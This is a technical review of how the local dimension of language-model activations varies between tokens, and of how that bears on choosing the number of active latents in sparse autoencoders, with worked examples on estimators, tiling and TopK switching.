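# Varying local dimension and the choice of per-token sparsity in sparse autoencoders

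## Sparse autoencoders, active latents and local dimension

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, use SAEs to look for the concepts that a language model represents as it processes text. Every SAE needs a rule for how many directions each sum may use. Several common designs use the same number for every internal state, although the states may vary in many more ways in some regions than in others. Whether the number should follow that variation is a question about both geometry and engineering.

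### Activations and the basic SAE

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) holds a list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. The resulting list is the token's activation at that layer. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that SAE researchers still use for tests, the list has 768 entries, so an activation can be pictured as a point in 768-dimensional space. Its position depends on the token and the text before it, so a large corpus yields a cloud of many millions of points at each layer.

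The individual entries of an activation are hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two hypotheses about how activations represent concepts. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model has many more such directions than dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles. Neither hypothesis is established, and the survey lists counterexamples to the strong form of the linear one. But together they suggest finding a large dictionary of directions such that every activation is close to a sum of a few of them. Neuroscientists and signal processing researchers have worked on this problem, called sparse coding, since the 1990s. *Sparse Autoencoders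 Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes an early application of SAEs to language models.

The basic version, the ReLU SAE, has two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a learned matrix, b is a learned vector, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The entries of z are the latents. Each is zero or positive, and a latent is active when it is above zero. A decoder then turns the code back into an approximate activation x̂:

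x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N

Each latent zᵢ has its own dictionary direction dᵢ, and the vector c is the same for every token. The dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained dictionaries of 12,288 latents on GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activations, with an average of 16, 32 or 64 latents active per token.

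Training adjusts E, b, c and the directions to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty uses the sum of the latents (their L1 norm) as a substitute for the number of active latents, because that number stays constant under almost every small change to the network and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow. However, halving every latent and doubling the length of every direction would reduce the L1 penalty without changing the output. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

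The set of latents active on a token is its support. The size of the support is the active count, or L0:

L0(x) = the number of latents i with zᵢ > 0

Papers mostly report average L0, the number of active latents per token averaged over many tokens. An average L0 of 32 could mean 32 active latents on every token, or 2 on half the tokens and 62 on the rest.

One reason to keep few latents active is that a person can look through 32 latents but not 12,288. The deeper reason is that reconstruction alone does not single out any particular directions. A dictionary with two latents for each of the 768 axes, one pointing each way, reproduces every activation exactly, but we learn nothing from its directions. If activations really are sums of a few concept directions, a dictionary containing those directions will reconstruct activations better than an arbitrary one only when the active count is small.

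It is less clear how small the number of active latents should be. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between the average number of active latents and the unexplained variance, with no bend in the curve to indicate a right number. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition, but noted that confirming it would take many more experiments. Another possible explanation is that each token has its own sharp bend, for example at 5 latents for one and 90 for another, and averaging over tokens smooths the bends away.

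### Local dimension

The local dimension m of a dataset is the number of independent directions in which the data vary near a given point. It is 0 if the data all sit at one spot, 1 along a curve and 2 on a sheet, even if the curve or sheet winds through a space of 768 dimensions. A manifold is a shape that looks like flat space of the same dimension around every point.

One can estimate the local dimension m by counting a point's neighbours at different radii. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) explain in *The structure of the token space for large language models* that the volume within a small distance r of a point grows in proportion to rᵐ. Doubling the radius therefore multiplies the number of neighbours by roughly 2ᵐ, which is two on a curve and four on a sheet. The slope of a plot of log count against log radius gives m.

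A cloud of points can have different local dimensions in different places. When a straight line pierces a plane, for example, points away from the crossing have local dimension 1 on the line and 2 on the plane. Together, the line and plane form a stratified space, a shape made of smooth pieces (strata) whose dimensions may differ. The strata here are the plane without the crossing point (dimension 2), the two halves of the line (dimension 1) and the crossing point itself (dimension 0). The shape is not a manifold, because around the crossing it looks like neither a line nor a plane. Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, conjecture that the final-layer vectors of language models form a stratified space.

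Counting neighbours reveals where the line meets the plane. For a point on the line one unit from the plane, the number of neighbours within radius r grows in proportion to r until r reaches 1. Beyond that, the ball includes part of the plane and the count grows faster, so the log-log plot bends. Robinson and colleagues read such bends as a sign that the data do not form a manifold. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) reports highly variable local dimension in the input vectors of four open models. The estimated dimension depends on the radius used, and real activations probably vary slightly in almost every direction, so any figure for m depends on a decision about which variations are too small to count.

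### Why m dimensions call for about m latents

Suppose the same K latents are active throughout a region around some point. Every reconstruction in that region is then c plus a weighted sum of K fixed directions, so the reconstructions can vary in at most K independent ways. If the data vary in m independent ways and m is larger than K, the SAE cannot reconstruct all of the data exactly. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to prove that an SAE with K below m can keep its error low only by changing its support, the set of active latents, between nearby points. A single support needs at least m latents to describe the whole region.

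Reconstructing a flat region of dimension m can take m + 1 latents, and never takes more. Suppose the region is a short line segment some distance from c, so that m is 1. A single latent can only produce points along one ray from c, so it can't reconstruct the whole segment unless the segment lies on such a ray. Two latents aimed just beyond the ends of the segment are enough, since mixing them in positive proportions reaches every point in between. For a flat patch, three latents aimed at the corners of a surrounding triangle are enough. In effect, m of the latents account for the variation within the region and one carries the reconstruction from c out to it, which is why the number needed is given as "about m".

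A curved manifold can have a lower local dimension than the flat space needed to contain it. A circle, for example, has local dimension 1 but needs a plane. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the two dimensions in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. By their definition, an SAE captures a manifold when one small, fixed group of latents can reproduce every point on it to within a chosen tolerance, which requires the group to span the containing flat space. Alternatively, different latents can cover different stretches of the curve, which is called tiling. Tiling can keep the number of latents active at each point low, but it uses more of the dictionary, and no single group covers the whole manifold. The estimate of about m therefore holds for a region small enough to be nearly flat, while the relevant number for a larger, curved region is the dimension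 of the flat space that contains it.

### Should the count follow the dimension?

If the local dimension m differs between tokens, the number of active latents may need to differ too. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) poses the problem in terms of concepts. Earlier work had found truth along a single direction and the days of the week in a two-dimensional subspace. TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latents on every token, cannot adapt to such differences, whereas a ReLU SAE can, because its number of positive latents can vary. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) treats a match between the number of active dimensions and the manifold's dimension as the target, and proves that its own method achieves this in a limiting case.

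The clearest example is the BOS token, the beginning-of-sequence marker that many models place in front of every text. In a transformer of this kind, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, has only the BOS token itself to draw on at the first position. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention there reduces to a fixed linear map, identical for all prompts. The remaining parts of each layer treat every position separately. The BOS token thus starts from the same vector and goes through the same operations in every text, so its activations at any given layer are all the same point and have a local dimension of zero.

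One latent in the direction of this point can reproduce it exactly, so no others are needed. Bussmann and colleagues saw something close to this in an SAE whose number of active latents could vary. It activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others, and the BOS tokens formed a peak at the low end. They attributed this to BOS activations not containing much information, which is right in the sense that knowing the token is BOS fully determines its activation. The activation can still be large. Sun and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, some entries in first-token activations are several orders of magnitude above the usual scale.

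The general case for a varying count, however, has to come from ordinary tokens. BOS is trivial to recognise and can be left out of the training data, as Lieberum and colleagues (2024) did in *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of SAEs.

### Dimension, concepts and useful latents

Local dimension, the number of useful latents and the number of concepts present can differ a good deal on ordinary tokens, although the first two are both low on the BOS token. Papers often treat all three as one quantity. Lubana and colleagues, for instance, describe intrinsic dimension as "an approximation of the number of concepts necessary to explain the data".

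The number of concepts present on a token can differ from the local dimension. In the model that Bhalla and colleagues analyse, an activation is a sum of points, one from the manifold of each concept present. For example, a token might involve a day of the week, which lies on a circle, and a colour, which they found on a curved surface with hue and lightness as its coordinates. If both vary freely and independently, there are two concepts, but the local dimension is 1 + 2 = 3 and the containing flat space has dimension 2 + 3 = 5. A concept can also be present without adding to the local dimension, as "French" is when all the activations in a neighbourhood come from text that is French to the same degree. An SAE may still properly have a latent for it. This seems to me a serious objection to setting the active count equal to m, since a concept can matter on a token without varying among nearby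 activations.

The number of latents worth activating depends on the SAE as well as on the data. Suppose the loss includes a penalty λ for each active latent, and the data in some region vary along orthogonal directions. Leaving out a direction adds its variance to the average error, so activating a latent for it reduces the total loss only if that variance exceeds λ. A region with three high-variance directions and seven low-variance ones has local dimension 10 but might justify only three active latents, or five if λ were smaller. Dictionary size also matters. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) compares SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on a circle. Tiling the circle with more latents, each active on a limited arc, slightly reduced the total loss, though the circle's dimension was 1 throughout.

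Li and Sarwate's experiment shows roughly how far the number of active entries can be from the dimension. They trained seven dictionaries, with between 8 and 32 active entries each, and a gate that weighted the dictionaries for each input. They then sorted the inputs into five strata and counted how many principal components (the directions of greatest variance) it took to cover 75% of the variance in each. For Llama-3.2-1B, a stratum of dimension 2 had an average active count of 18.4, and one of dimension 16 had 18.6. The lowest count, 11.7, was for a stratum of dimension 4. The set-up probably exaggerates the mismatch, because no dictionary could use fewer than 8 entries, and because principal components measure the dimension of the flat space around a whole stratum, which can be much larger than the local dimension. Even so, an active count that comes from minimising error can't be treated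 as a measurement of m without further argument.

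## How far local dimension varies between tokens

Researchers estimate local dimension from distances between data points, because an SAE's active count does not measure it. The estimates vary widely between tokens and just as widely between methods. For GPT-2's token embeddings, published medians range from 14 to 507. Judging how much of the spread is real requires knowing how the estimators work and where they go wrong.

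### Estimating dimension from distances

The counting method takes one token at a time. In their 2024 paper, Robinson and colleagues measure the distance from a token to every other token, sort the results and fit a straight line by least squares:

log N(r) ≈ log C + m log r

Here N(r) is the number of neighbours within radius r, C depends on how densely the points lie, and the slope m is the estimated dimension.

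Suppose a token has 5 neighbours within distance 1, 21 within distance 2 and 78 within distance 4. In base-2 logarithms, the distances are 0, 1 and 2, and the counts are 2.32, 4.39 and 6.29. The best-fitting line through these points has a slope of 1.98, so the local dimension is about 2 and the data near this token resemble a sheet.

The fit requires choosing a range of radii. Very small balls contain too few points for a stable count, and very large ones take in curvature or other strata. Robinson and colleagues use a middle band, which for GPT-2 starts at the tenth neighbour, and they found that the right band is sensitive to the shape of the curve.

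Local dimension is much harder to estimate when it is high. From a token's 10th nearest neighbour to its 50,000th, the number of neighbours grows 5,000-fold. The radius containing them would grow about 71-fold on a two-dimensional sheet, but only 2% in 400 dimensions. An estimate in the hundreds therefore depends on tiny differences in distance, and anything else that makes the distances nearly equal will look like high dimension.

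The main alternative uses only the nearest neighbours. For each point, the TwoNN estimator takes the ratio μ of the distance to the second neighbour to the distance to the first. If the points lie evenly over a region of dimension m, the probability that μ exceeds t is t⁻ᵐ. The median ratio is then 1.41 on a sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions. Combining N points gives

m ≈ N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N)

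The Levina–Bickel estimator works similarly but uses k neighbours of each point. Both methods assume that density is roughly even across each small neighbourhood, and both need a lot of data when m is large. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, generated points of known dimension in a 768-dimensional space and applied TwoNN to groups of at most 800 points. TwoNN estimated dimensions of 5 and 15 as 5 and 14, but it underestimated 40 as 28 and 80 as 45.

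### Input embeddings

Most estimates for individual tokens concern input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each vocabulary entry before any processing. Robinson and colleagues' 2024 paper covers GPT-2, Mistral-7B and the mathematics model Llemma-7B. In GPT-2, tokens containing a digit had a median dimension of 15.8, against 498 for all other tokens. Robinson and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, adds Pythia-6.9B and fits separate slopes at small and large radii. The table gives medians, with lower and upper quartiles in brackets.

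| Model (entries per vector) | 2024, tokens without digits | 2025, small radii | 2025, large radii | Tokens where the 2025 test rejects a manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (768) | 498 (384–566) | 389 (20–531) | 14 (8–32) | 68 of 50,257 |
| Llemma-7B (4,096) | 10.5 (9.4–11.2) | 4,096 (4,096–4,096) | 11 (8–14) | 33 of 32,016 |
| Mistral-7B (4,096) | 5.6 (5.1–6.1) | 48 (9–220) | 6 (5–9) | 40 of 32,016 |
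| Pythia-6.9B (4,096) | – | 108 (2–235) | 5 (2–145) | 54 of 50,254 |

Local dimension often varies more with the choice of radius than with the choice of token. Llemma-7B's median is 11 at large radii and 4,096 at small ones, which is the maximum possible because each vector has 4,096 entries. The 2024 figures for Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B resemble the large-radius figures from 2025, whereas the 2024 figure for GPT-2 resembles the small-radius figure. The large difference between models in the 2024 results may therefore come from the radii that each fit happened to cover.

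Some evidence suggests that the large-radius dimension is more meaningful. Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, found two distinct slopes at most Llemma-7B tokens. They suggest that the large-radius dimension, typically 5 to 10, reflects differences in meaning, while the small-radius one mostly reflects noise and the model's uncertainty. They then estimated the dimension without using the embeddings, by prompting the model with each token alone and recording the three highest probabilities at each of 30 positions in the response. They used these 90 numbers as the token's coordinates, and the resulting dimensions were close to the large-radius ones. If small-scale variation has so little effect on the model's output, an SAE probably loses little by ignoring it.

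### Testing for a manifold

The 2025 test checks for changes of slope at each token. The slope can change even where no strata cross. For example, a narrow strip looks two-dimensional at radii below its width and one-dimensional at radii above it. Robinson and colleagues model such thickened shapes as fibre bundles, and prove that in a fibre bundle the slope can only fall as the radius grows. Their test therefore rejects the manifold hypothesis at any token where the slope changes significantly, and also rejects the fibre bundle hypothesis if the slope rises. A rejection can mean either an irregular point, such as a crossing, or very strong curvature.

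Tests reject the manifold hypothesis for 68 tokens in GPT-2, and for 19 of those they also reject the fibre bundle hypothesis. They reject both for 3 tokens in Mistral-7B, 1 in Llemma-7B and none in Pythia-6.9B. In every model, the manifold rejections cover roughly 0.1% of the vocabulary. If the significance threshold of 0.001 applied to each token separately, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, and about 32 in each of the others. The paper describes its smallest p-values as accounting for multiple testing, but unless the correction covers the whole vocabulary, most of the rejections could be due to chance. A few are probably real in any case, since GPT-2's smallest p-value, about 3 in 100 million, would be surprising even among 50,000 tests.

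The paper finds that GPT-2's rejecting tokens begin words, that Pythia-6.9B's are nearly all fragments with little meaning of their own, and that the other two models have both kinds. Its lists fit this description only loosely, since about a third of the GPT-2 tokens are not marked as word beginnings and the Pythia list includes "psychotic", "Hebrew" and "chairman". The paper suggests multiple meanings as the cause. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder" completes "launder", which can apply to clothes or money. But many words have several meanings, so the explanation needs a comparison with the non-rejecting tokens.

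The spread in dimension matters more for SAEs than the rejections. A token well inside a two-dimensional stratum and one well inside a ten-dimensional stratum can both have perfectly straight plots, so the test could reject very few tokens even when different tokens need different numbers of active latents.

### Short vectors and inflated estimates

Quemy's main finding is that much of the spread in estimated local dimension among input embeddings comes from a group of unusually short vectors. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated vectors of length ρ are nearly at right angles, so they lie about 1.41ρ apart. A vector close to the origin is only about ρ from either one. The nearest neighbours of an ordinary token are therefore short vectors, all at nearly the same distance. An estimator that assumes even density gives a very high dimension when the distances are this similar.

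To test this, Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' released code on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, with and without the shortest 10% of the vectors. At small radii, removing these vectors cut the median dimension from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82% to zero. At large radii, the median rose only from 46 to 57. The number of tokens for which the test rejected a manifold fell from 3 to 2, again no more than expected by chance at a threshold of 0.001.

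A second experiment, using the Levina–Bickel estimator with 20 neighbours, shows that the trim did not lower the median simply by removing high-dimensional tokens. The short vectors it removed had a low median dimension of 14. Of the remaining tokens, 93.5% had lower estimates after the trim, and those with the highest estimates fell furthest. Scaling every vector to the same length, without removing any, gave the same median as the trim, 24. The longest vectors had been affected most. Before either change, 54% of the longest quarter had estimates above 300, compared with 4% of the shortest quarter. Vector length may therefore explain part of the gap between GPT-2's digit tokens and the rest, although nobody seems to have checked.

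Sample size has a large effect too. For Pythia-160M, with the short vectors left in, TwoNN gave a dimension estimate of 161 on a random 1,000 tokens, 78 on 4,000, 28 on 16,000 and 14 on the full vocabulary. Two studies that use different numbers of points can therefore get estimates that differ tenfold for the same set of vectors.

Quemy also divided the vocabularies of eleven models into regions of up to 800 tokens. After the trim, the estimated dimension of the typical region in each model was within about 10% of the estimate for the whole vocabulary. Quemy concludes that every region has the same dimension, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Each regional estimate combines hundreds of tokens, so it would hide differences between neighbouring tokens, and the method underestimates dimensions above about 15. The result is still evidence against large areas of the vocabulary having dimensions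 in the hundreds while others have ten.

### Last-layer activations

SAEs are usually applied to activations from the middle of a model, where a token's vector depends on the text before it. The word "bank" has a single input embedding but a different activation in every sentence, so the local dimension around its embedding may be only weakly related to the local dimension around its activations at layer 12. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the input embeddings persist in the output of almost any transformer. But the theorem concerns whole sequences of tokens and doesn't give the local dimension of activations at intermediate layers.

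Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, come closest to the measurement needed for SAEs. They sampled 60,000 token vectors from thousands of passages, found the 128 nearest neighbours of each, and used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of each neighbourhood. In the last layer of RoBERTa, an older model that reads text in both directions, tokens from a set of task-oriented dialogues had a median dimension near 7, with the middle half between about 5.5 and 8.

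Part of this spread must be sampling error. With 128 independent ratios, TwoNN has a standard error of about 9%, so if the true dimension were 7 everywhere, the middle half of the estimates would run from about 6.6 to 7.4. The observed range is three times as wide. Uneven density could explain some of the excess, as could the overlap between points in a neighbourhood, which means the ratios are not fully independent. Noise also matters, since adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every entry raised the estimates by more than one.

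A fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that the estimates reflect something real. After further training on the dialogues, the model's estimates for dialogue tokens fell sharply, while those for Wikipedia and Reddit tokens barely changed. An error caused only by sample size or the choice of neighbourhood should have affected the estimates equally before and after training.

Differences between kinds of text are modest but consistent. Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, treated the last-layer vectors of each text as one cloud and calculated a single dimension for it. Their main estimator, persistent homology dimension, depends on how the length of the shortest network connecting a sample of points grows with the size of the sample. Using Gemma-2-2B, they found averages of:

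- 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical text
- 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles
- 9 to 10.5 for essays, opinion and fiction

The order was nearly the same with Qwen and RoBERTa. The study excluded texts with estimates below 2 or above 18, so extreme cases could not appear.

Dimension varies with more than genre. In a separate collection that has each text in three versions, the average rose from 9.5 for elementary English to 12.5 for advanced English, a larger gap than between science and fiction. Dimension also rose with word variety and fell with repetition between sentences, so a scientific abstract that repeats the same terms may score low partly because of that repetition. Pedashenko and colleagues then had a language model rewrite 40 texts to be more personal or more formal. The personal rewrites had higher dimensions, as expected, but the formal ones gave mixed results.

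Although the local dimension is near 10, Pedashenko and colleagues estimate that these clouds curve so much that they need a flat space of about 60 dimensions. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from the finding that the estimated local dimension correlates most strongly with the share of variance that the first 60 or so principal components explain. If the figure is roughly right, an SAE that used one fixed group of latents for a whole text would need several times more latents than the local dimension suggests.

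None of these numbers measures the local dimension at a single token. A text's cloud contains commas, names and verbs from distant parts of activation space, and a token's nearest neighbour may be much further away in the same text than in a large corpus. Pedashenko and colleagues cite Ruppik and colleagues for the claim that rare terms have higher local dimension than common ones, but the experiments in *Less is More* compare datasets and stages of training, and do not sort tokens by frequency.

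Li and Sarwate looked for strata directly, using their gate and seven dictionaries. They used 500 texts from each of six sources, including film reviews, tweets and news, and texts from similar sources tended to end up in the same stratum. The number of principal components needed varied between strata in the other models, as it did in Llama-3.2-1B. It ranged from 5 to 15 in RoBERTa and from 3 to 12 in a small distilled DeepSeek model.

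The sorting by sparsity is much weaker evidence. Weighting all seven dictionaries equally would produce an average of exactly 20 active entries, and RoBERTa's five strata averaged between 19.5 and 20.7, so the gate had hardly separated them by sparsity. In the DeepSeek model, a stratum of dimension 3 averaged 21.3 active entries and one of dimension 9 averaged 17.0, the reverse of what one would expect if the gate had matched sparsity to dimension. The researchers also fixed the number of strata at five in advance. The experiment does suggest that different kinds of text occupy regions with different amounts of linear variation, but it can't show how many regions there are or what their local dimensions are.

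### Middle layers

Studies of the middle layers mostly report one dimension estimate per layer. As *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) points out, an image model turns each image into one point per layer, but a language model turns each prompt into many, so researchers have to decide which points to include in the estimate. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) uses only the last token of each passage, with 10,000 passages at a time, and finds that dimension peaks in the middle layers of every model tested. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models, although their activation vectors have from 768 to 2,048 components.

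Such averages can hide any amount of variation between tokens. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, applies the Levina–Bickel method to activations from 50 arithmetic problems, with at most 30 generated tokens for each. The calculation uses every token's neighbours but combines them into one figure for the layer. A layer where every token had dimension 20 could give the same result as one where some had 12 and others 60. The sample of at most 1,500 activations is also small for estimating anything above a few dimensions.

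Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, treated the tokens of each prompt as a point cloud. They used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of 2,244 prompts, each cut to 1,024 tokens, at every layer of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Dimension generally peaked in the early to middle layers. It was higher for prompts whose next tokens were harder for the model to predict, and this correlation was strongest around the peak. If the same held for individual tokens, an SAE might need more latents where the text is hard to predict.

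Pedashenko and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between dimension and prediction error after controlling for text length. Length can't explain Viswanathan and colleagues' result, because all their prompts were equally long. The results more likely differ because Pedashenko and colleagues looked only at the last layer and used a different estimator.

The choice of cloud can reverse a result. When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens within a prompt, the dimension of that prompt's cloud rose. Earlier work that took the last token from each of many prompts found that shuffling lowered the dimension. Both results can be correct, because the first concerns how the tokens within a text differ and the second concerns how texts differ at their final token. An SAE has to reconstruct all tokens from all texts, so neither cloud matches its training data.

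*From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each Gaussian covers a region in which the activations vary along a few learned directions. Some regions are narrow and centre on particular tokens, while others are broad and contain activations that share a meaning. Gemma has more of the narrow regions and Llama more of the broad ones. This is good evidence that activation space is uneven where SAEs operate, but breadth is different from dimension, because a region can stretch a long way in one direction and hardly vary in any other. The share of narrow regions also grows as the total number of regions in the mixture increases.

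Measurements of how local dimension varies across individual tokens are missing for the middle layers. Ruppik and colleagues' method works at any layer and could provide them, but for layers before the last they report only the mean. A mean doesn't show whether tokens differ or whether dimension grows with a token's position in the text. The best per-token figures so far for activations in context come from the last layer, where local dimension varies by a factor of about 1.5 across the middle half of tokens, far less than the small-radius estimates for input embeddings had suggested.

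## What happens when the number of active latents does not match the local dimension

If local dimension varies, an SAE that activates the same number of latents for every token will have too few for some tokens and too many for others. With too few, the SAE has to switch between supports inside a region that is continuous in the data, though this may barely affect its average error. With too many, the extra latents fit noise or split directions that other latents already cover. Setting the count equal to the local dimension m would not always fix this, because the number of latents a token needs can differ from m.

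### Too few active latents

When the number of active latents K is below the local dimension m, no single support can cover the whole region around a point x. Lubana and colleagues use this to explain their result that an SAE with low error must switch supports between nearby activations.

How much this proves depends on what counts as low error. A tiny region has a low error even if the SAE reconstructs all of it as a single point. If reconstruction has to be exact, the support must change within every region around x, however small, but if some error is acceptable, the support has to change only across regions large enough that leaving out the missing directions would exceed that error. For a region with variance v along each of m perpendicular directions, a fixed support of K latents leaves an average error of at least (m − K)v, so an SAE with a lower error must be changing its support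 within the region.

The paper's main text also includes K = m, but the appendix proves the result only for K < m, and the result can fail when K = m. For example, if m = 2 and the activations are c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, with z₁ and z₂ each varying between 1 and 2, the activations fill a flat patch that the same two latents reproduce exactly.

However, the counterexample works only because the plane of the patch passes through c. If the plane missed c, a fixed support would need the extra latent that carries the reconstruction from c to the plane. The patch must also lie on the right side of c, because latents cannot be negative. If z₁ ran from −1 to 1, the SAE would need one latent for the positive values and another for the negative ones. Since c is the same for the whole dataset, the planes of most flat regions will miss it, so K = m usually leads to switching.

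### How a low average error can hide the misfit

Suppose the activations in some region are centred at c and vary along eight perpendicular directions, with an independent Gaussian distribution with variance 1 along each. An SAE can cover the region with sixteen latents, two for each direction. A TopK rule with k = 5 then keeps the five coefficients with the largest absolute values, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the other three.

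Those three coefficients are the smallest of the eight, and their squares average 0.04, 0.11 and 0.24, which add up to 0.39. The total variance is 8, so the SAE loses 4.9% of it. Always keeping the same five directions would lose 37.5%.

All of that improvement comes from switching. There are 56 ways to choose five directions out of eight, and each is equally likely to be the best, so two random activations from the region use the same five directions only one time in 56. Counting the two signs of each direction separately, the region has 56 × 2⁵ = 1,792 supports.

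| k | Variance lost, best k directions for each token | Variance lost, same k directions throughout | Sets of directions in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 7 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 8 |
| 6 | 1.9% | 25% | 28 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 37.5% | 56 |
| 4 | 10.3% | 50% | 70 |

Losing 5% of the variance would not alert anyone, because most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B, with k between 64 and 256, lose 11% to 16%.

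Lubana and colleagues conclude that switching destroys the local geometry of the data in the code. In this example the damage is only partial, because neighbouring supports usually differ in one direction and the five remaining coefficients are exact. However, each direction is missing from the code on three eighths of the tokens only because five other coefficients were larger, so someone who read an inactive latent as an absent concept would often be wrong.

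The code also jumps where the fifth and sixth largest coefficients are nearly equal. A tiny change in the activation can swap them, so that one latent falls from about half a standard deviation to zero while another appears. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, saw swaps like this in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 when they compared the latents active on a text with those active on a paraphrase of it. Latents that had only just made the top k on the original text dropped out on the paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above the cutoff. This shows that the cutoff is fragile, but the experiment did not measure local dimension, so it does not show that k was too small.

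### Tiling

On a curved region, switching can take the form of tiling, where each latent covers a limited stretch. For example, suppose an SAE reconstructs a circle of radius 1 centred on c with one active latent per point, using the nearest of n evenly spaced directions. The average error is 18% of the variance for n = 4, 5% for n = 8 and 0.6% for n = 24. A large dictionary can therefore make up for a small active count. The support still changes n times around the circle, even though K and m are both 1.

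SAEs can tile a manifold even when nothing limits the number of active latents. The SAEs in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that tiled a circle with up to 24 latents were ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which depends on the sum of the latent activations rather than the number of active latents. Two active latents are enough to reproduce any point on the circle exactly, whatever the size of the dictionary. With four evenly spaced directions, the two coefficients add up to 1.27 on average. The sum falls to 1.05 with eight directions and 1.006 with 24, because one direction is always almost aligned with the target. Extra latents therefore lower the penalty even though the number of active latents stays at two.

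The same paper raises the concern that common manifolds could use up the dictionary's latents. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, but a tenfold increase in latents cut it by only about a tenth. In a simulation with one such manifold and many simple on-or-off features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because most of its latents went to the manifold.

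When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, tiling stopped early and the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one pointing in each direction. A likely reason is that the encoder compares each latent's score with a fixed threshold, and the score grows with distance. A latent that covers 15 degrees either side of its direction at radius 1 would cover about 61 degrees at radius 2 and would never activate at radius 0.5. Real concepts often vary in strength, so this result is the best argument that tiling will not use up most of the latents in large dictionaries.

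A check on the Gemma Scope SAEs gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Some had between 10 and 100 latents whose directions nearly matched a neighbour's, with a cosine above 0.97. In the one SAE examined more closely, all those neighbours were dead, meaning they never activated. However, 24 latents spaced evenly around a circle are 15 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.966. The check could therefore miss such a tiling, and it would certainly miss a coarser one.

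Coarse tilings occur in language models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Using a crosscoder, a close relative of the SAE, they found ten latents that each respond to a range of counts. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a curve, which has local dimension 1 but twists so much that capturing 95% of its variance takes six dimensions. Only two or three of the ten latents are active at a time, and interpolating between them reproduces the curve closely. The rule of about m latents for a short stretch, or m + 1 if the stretch misses c, works well here.

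Results for other variables are less tidy. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B tile the depth of nested brackets, with one latent for depth zero and others that peak at particular depths. Using the same method for number size, it reports some selective latents but no ordered family. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture in Llama 3.1 8B. Latents covered overlapping stretches of each manifold, and the variance explained by the best n latents levelled off only when n was well above the dimension of the flat space containing the manifold.

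### Too many active latents

Now suppose that k is 20 in the eight-direction region. Eight latents can reproduce the activations, which leaves twelve more to select. Suppose also that each activation contains small random noise, with variance σ² in each of 768 dimensions, and that the dictionary has 12,288 latents pointing in unrelated directions. On any given token, the latent that best matches the noise will have a squared coefficient of about 15σ², so activating it removes about 2% of the noise and slightly lowers the error. This latent is active by chance but looks the same as one that marks a real concept.

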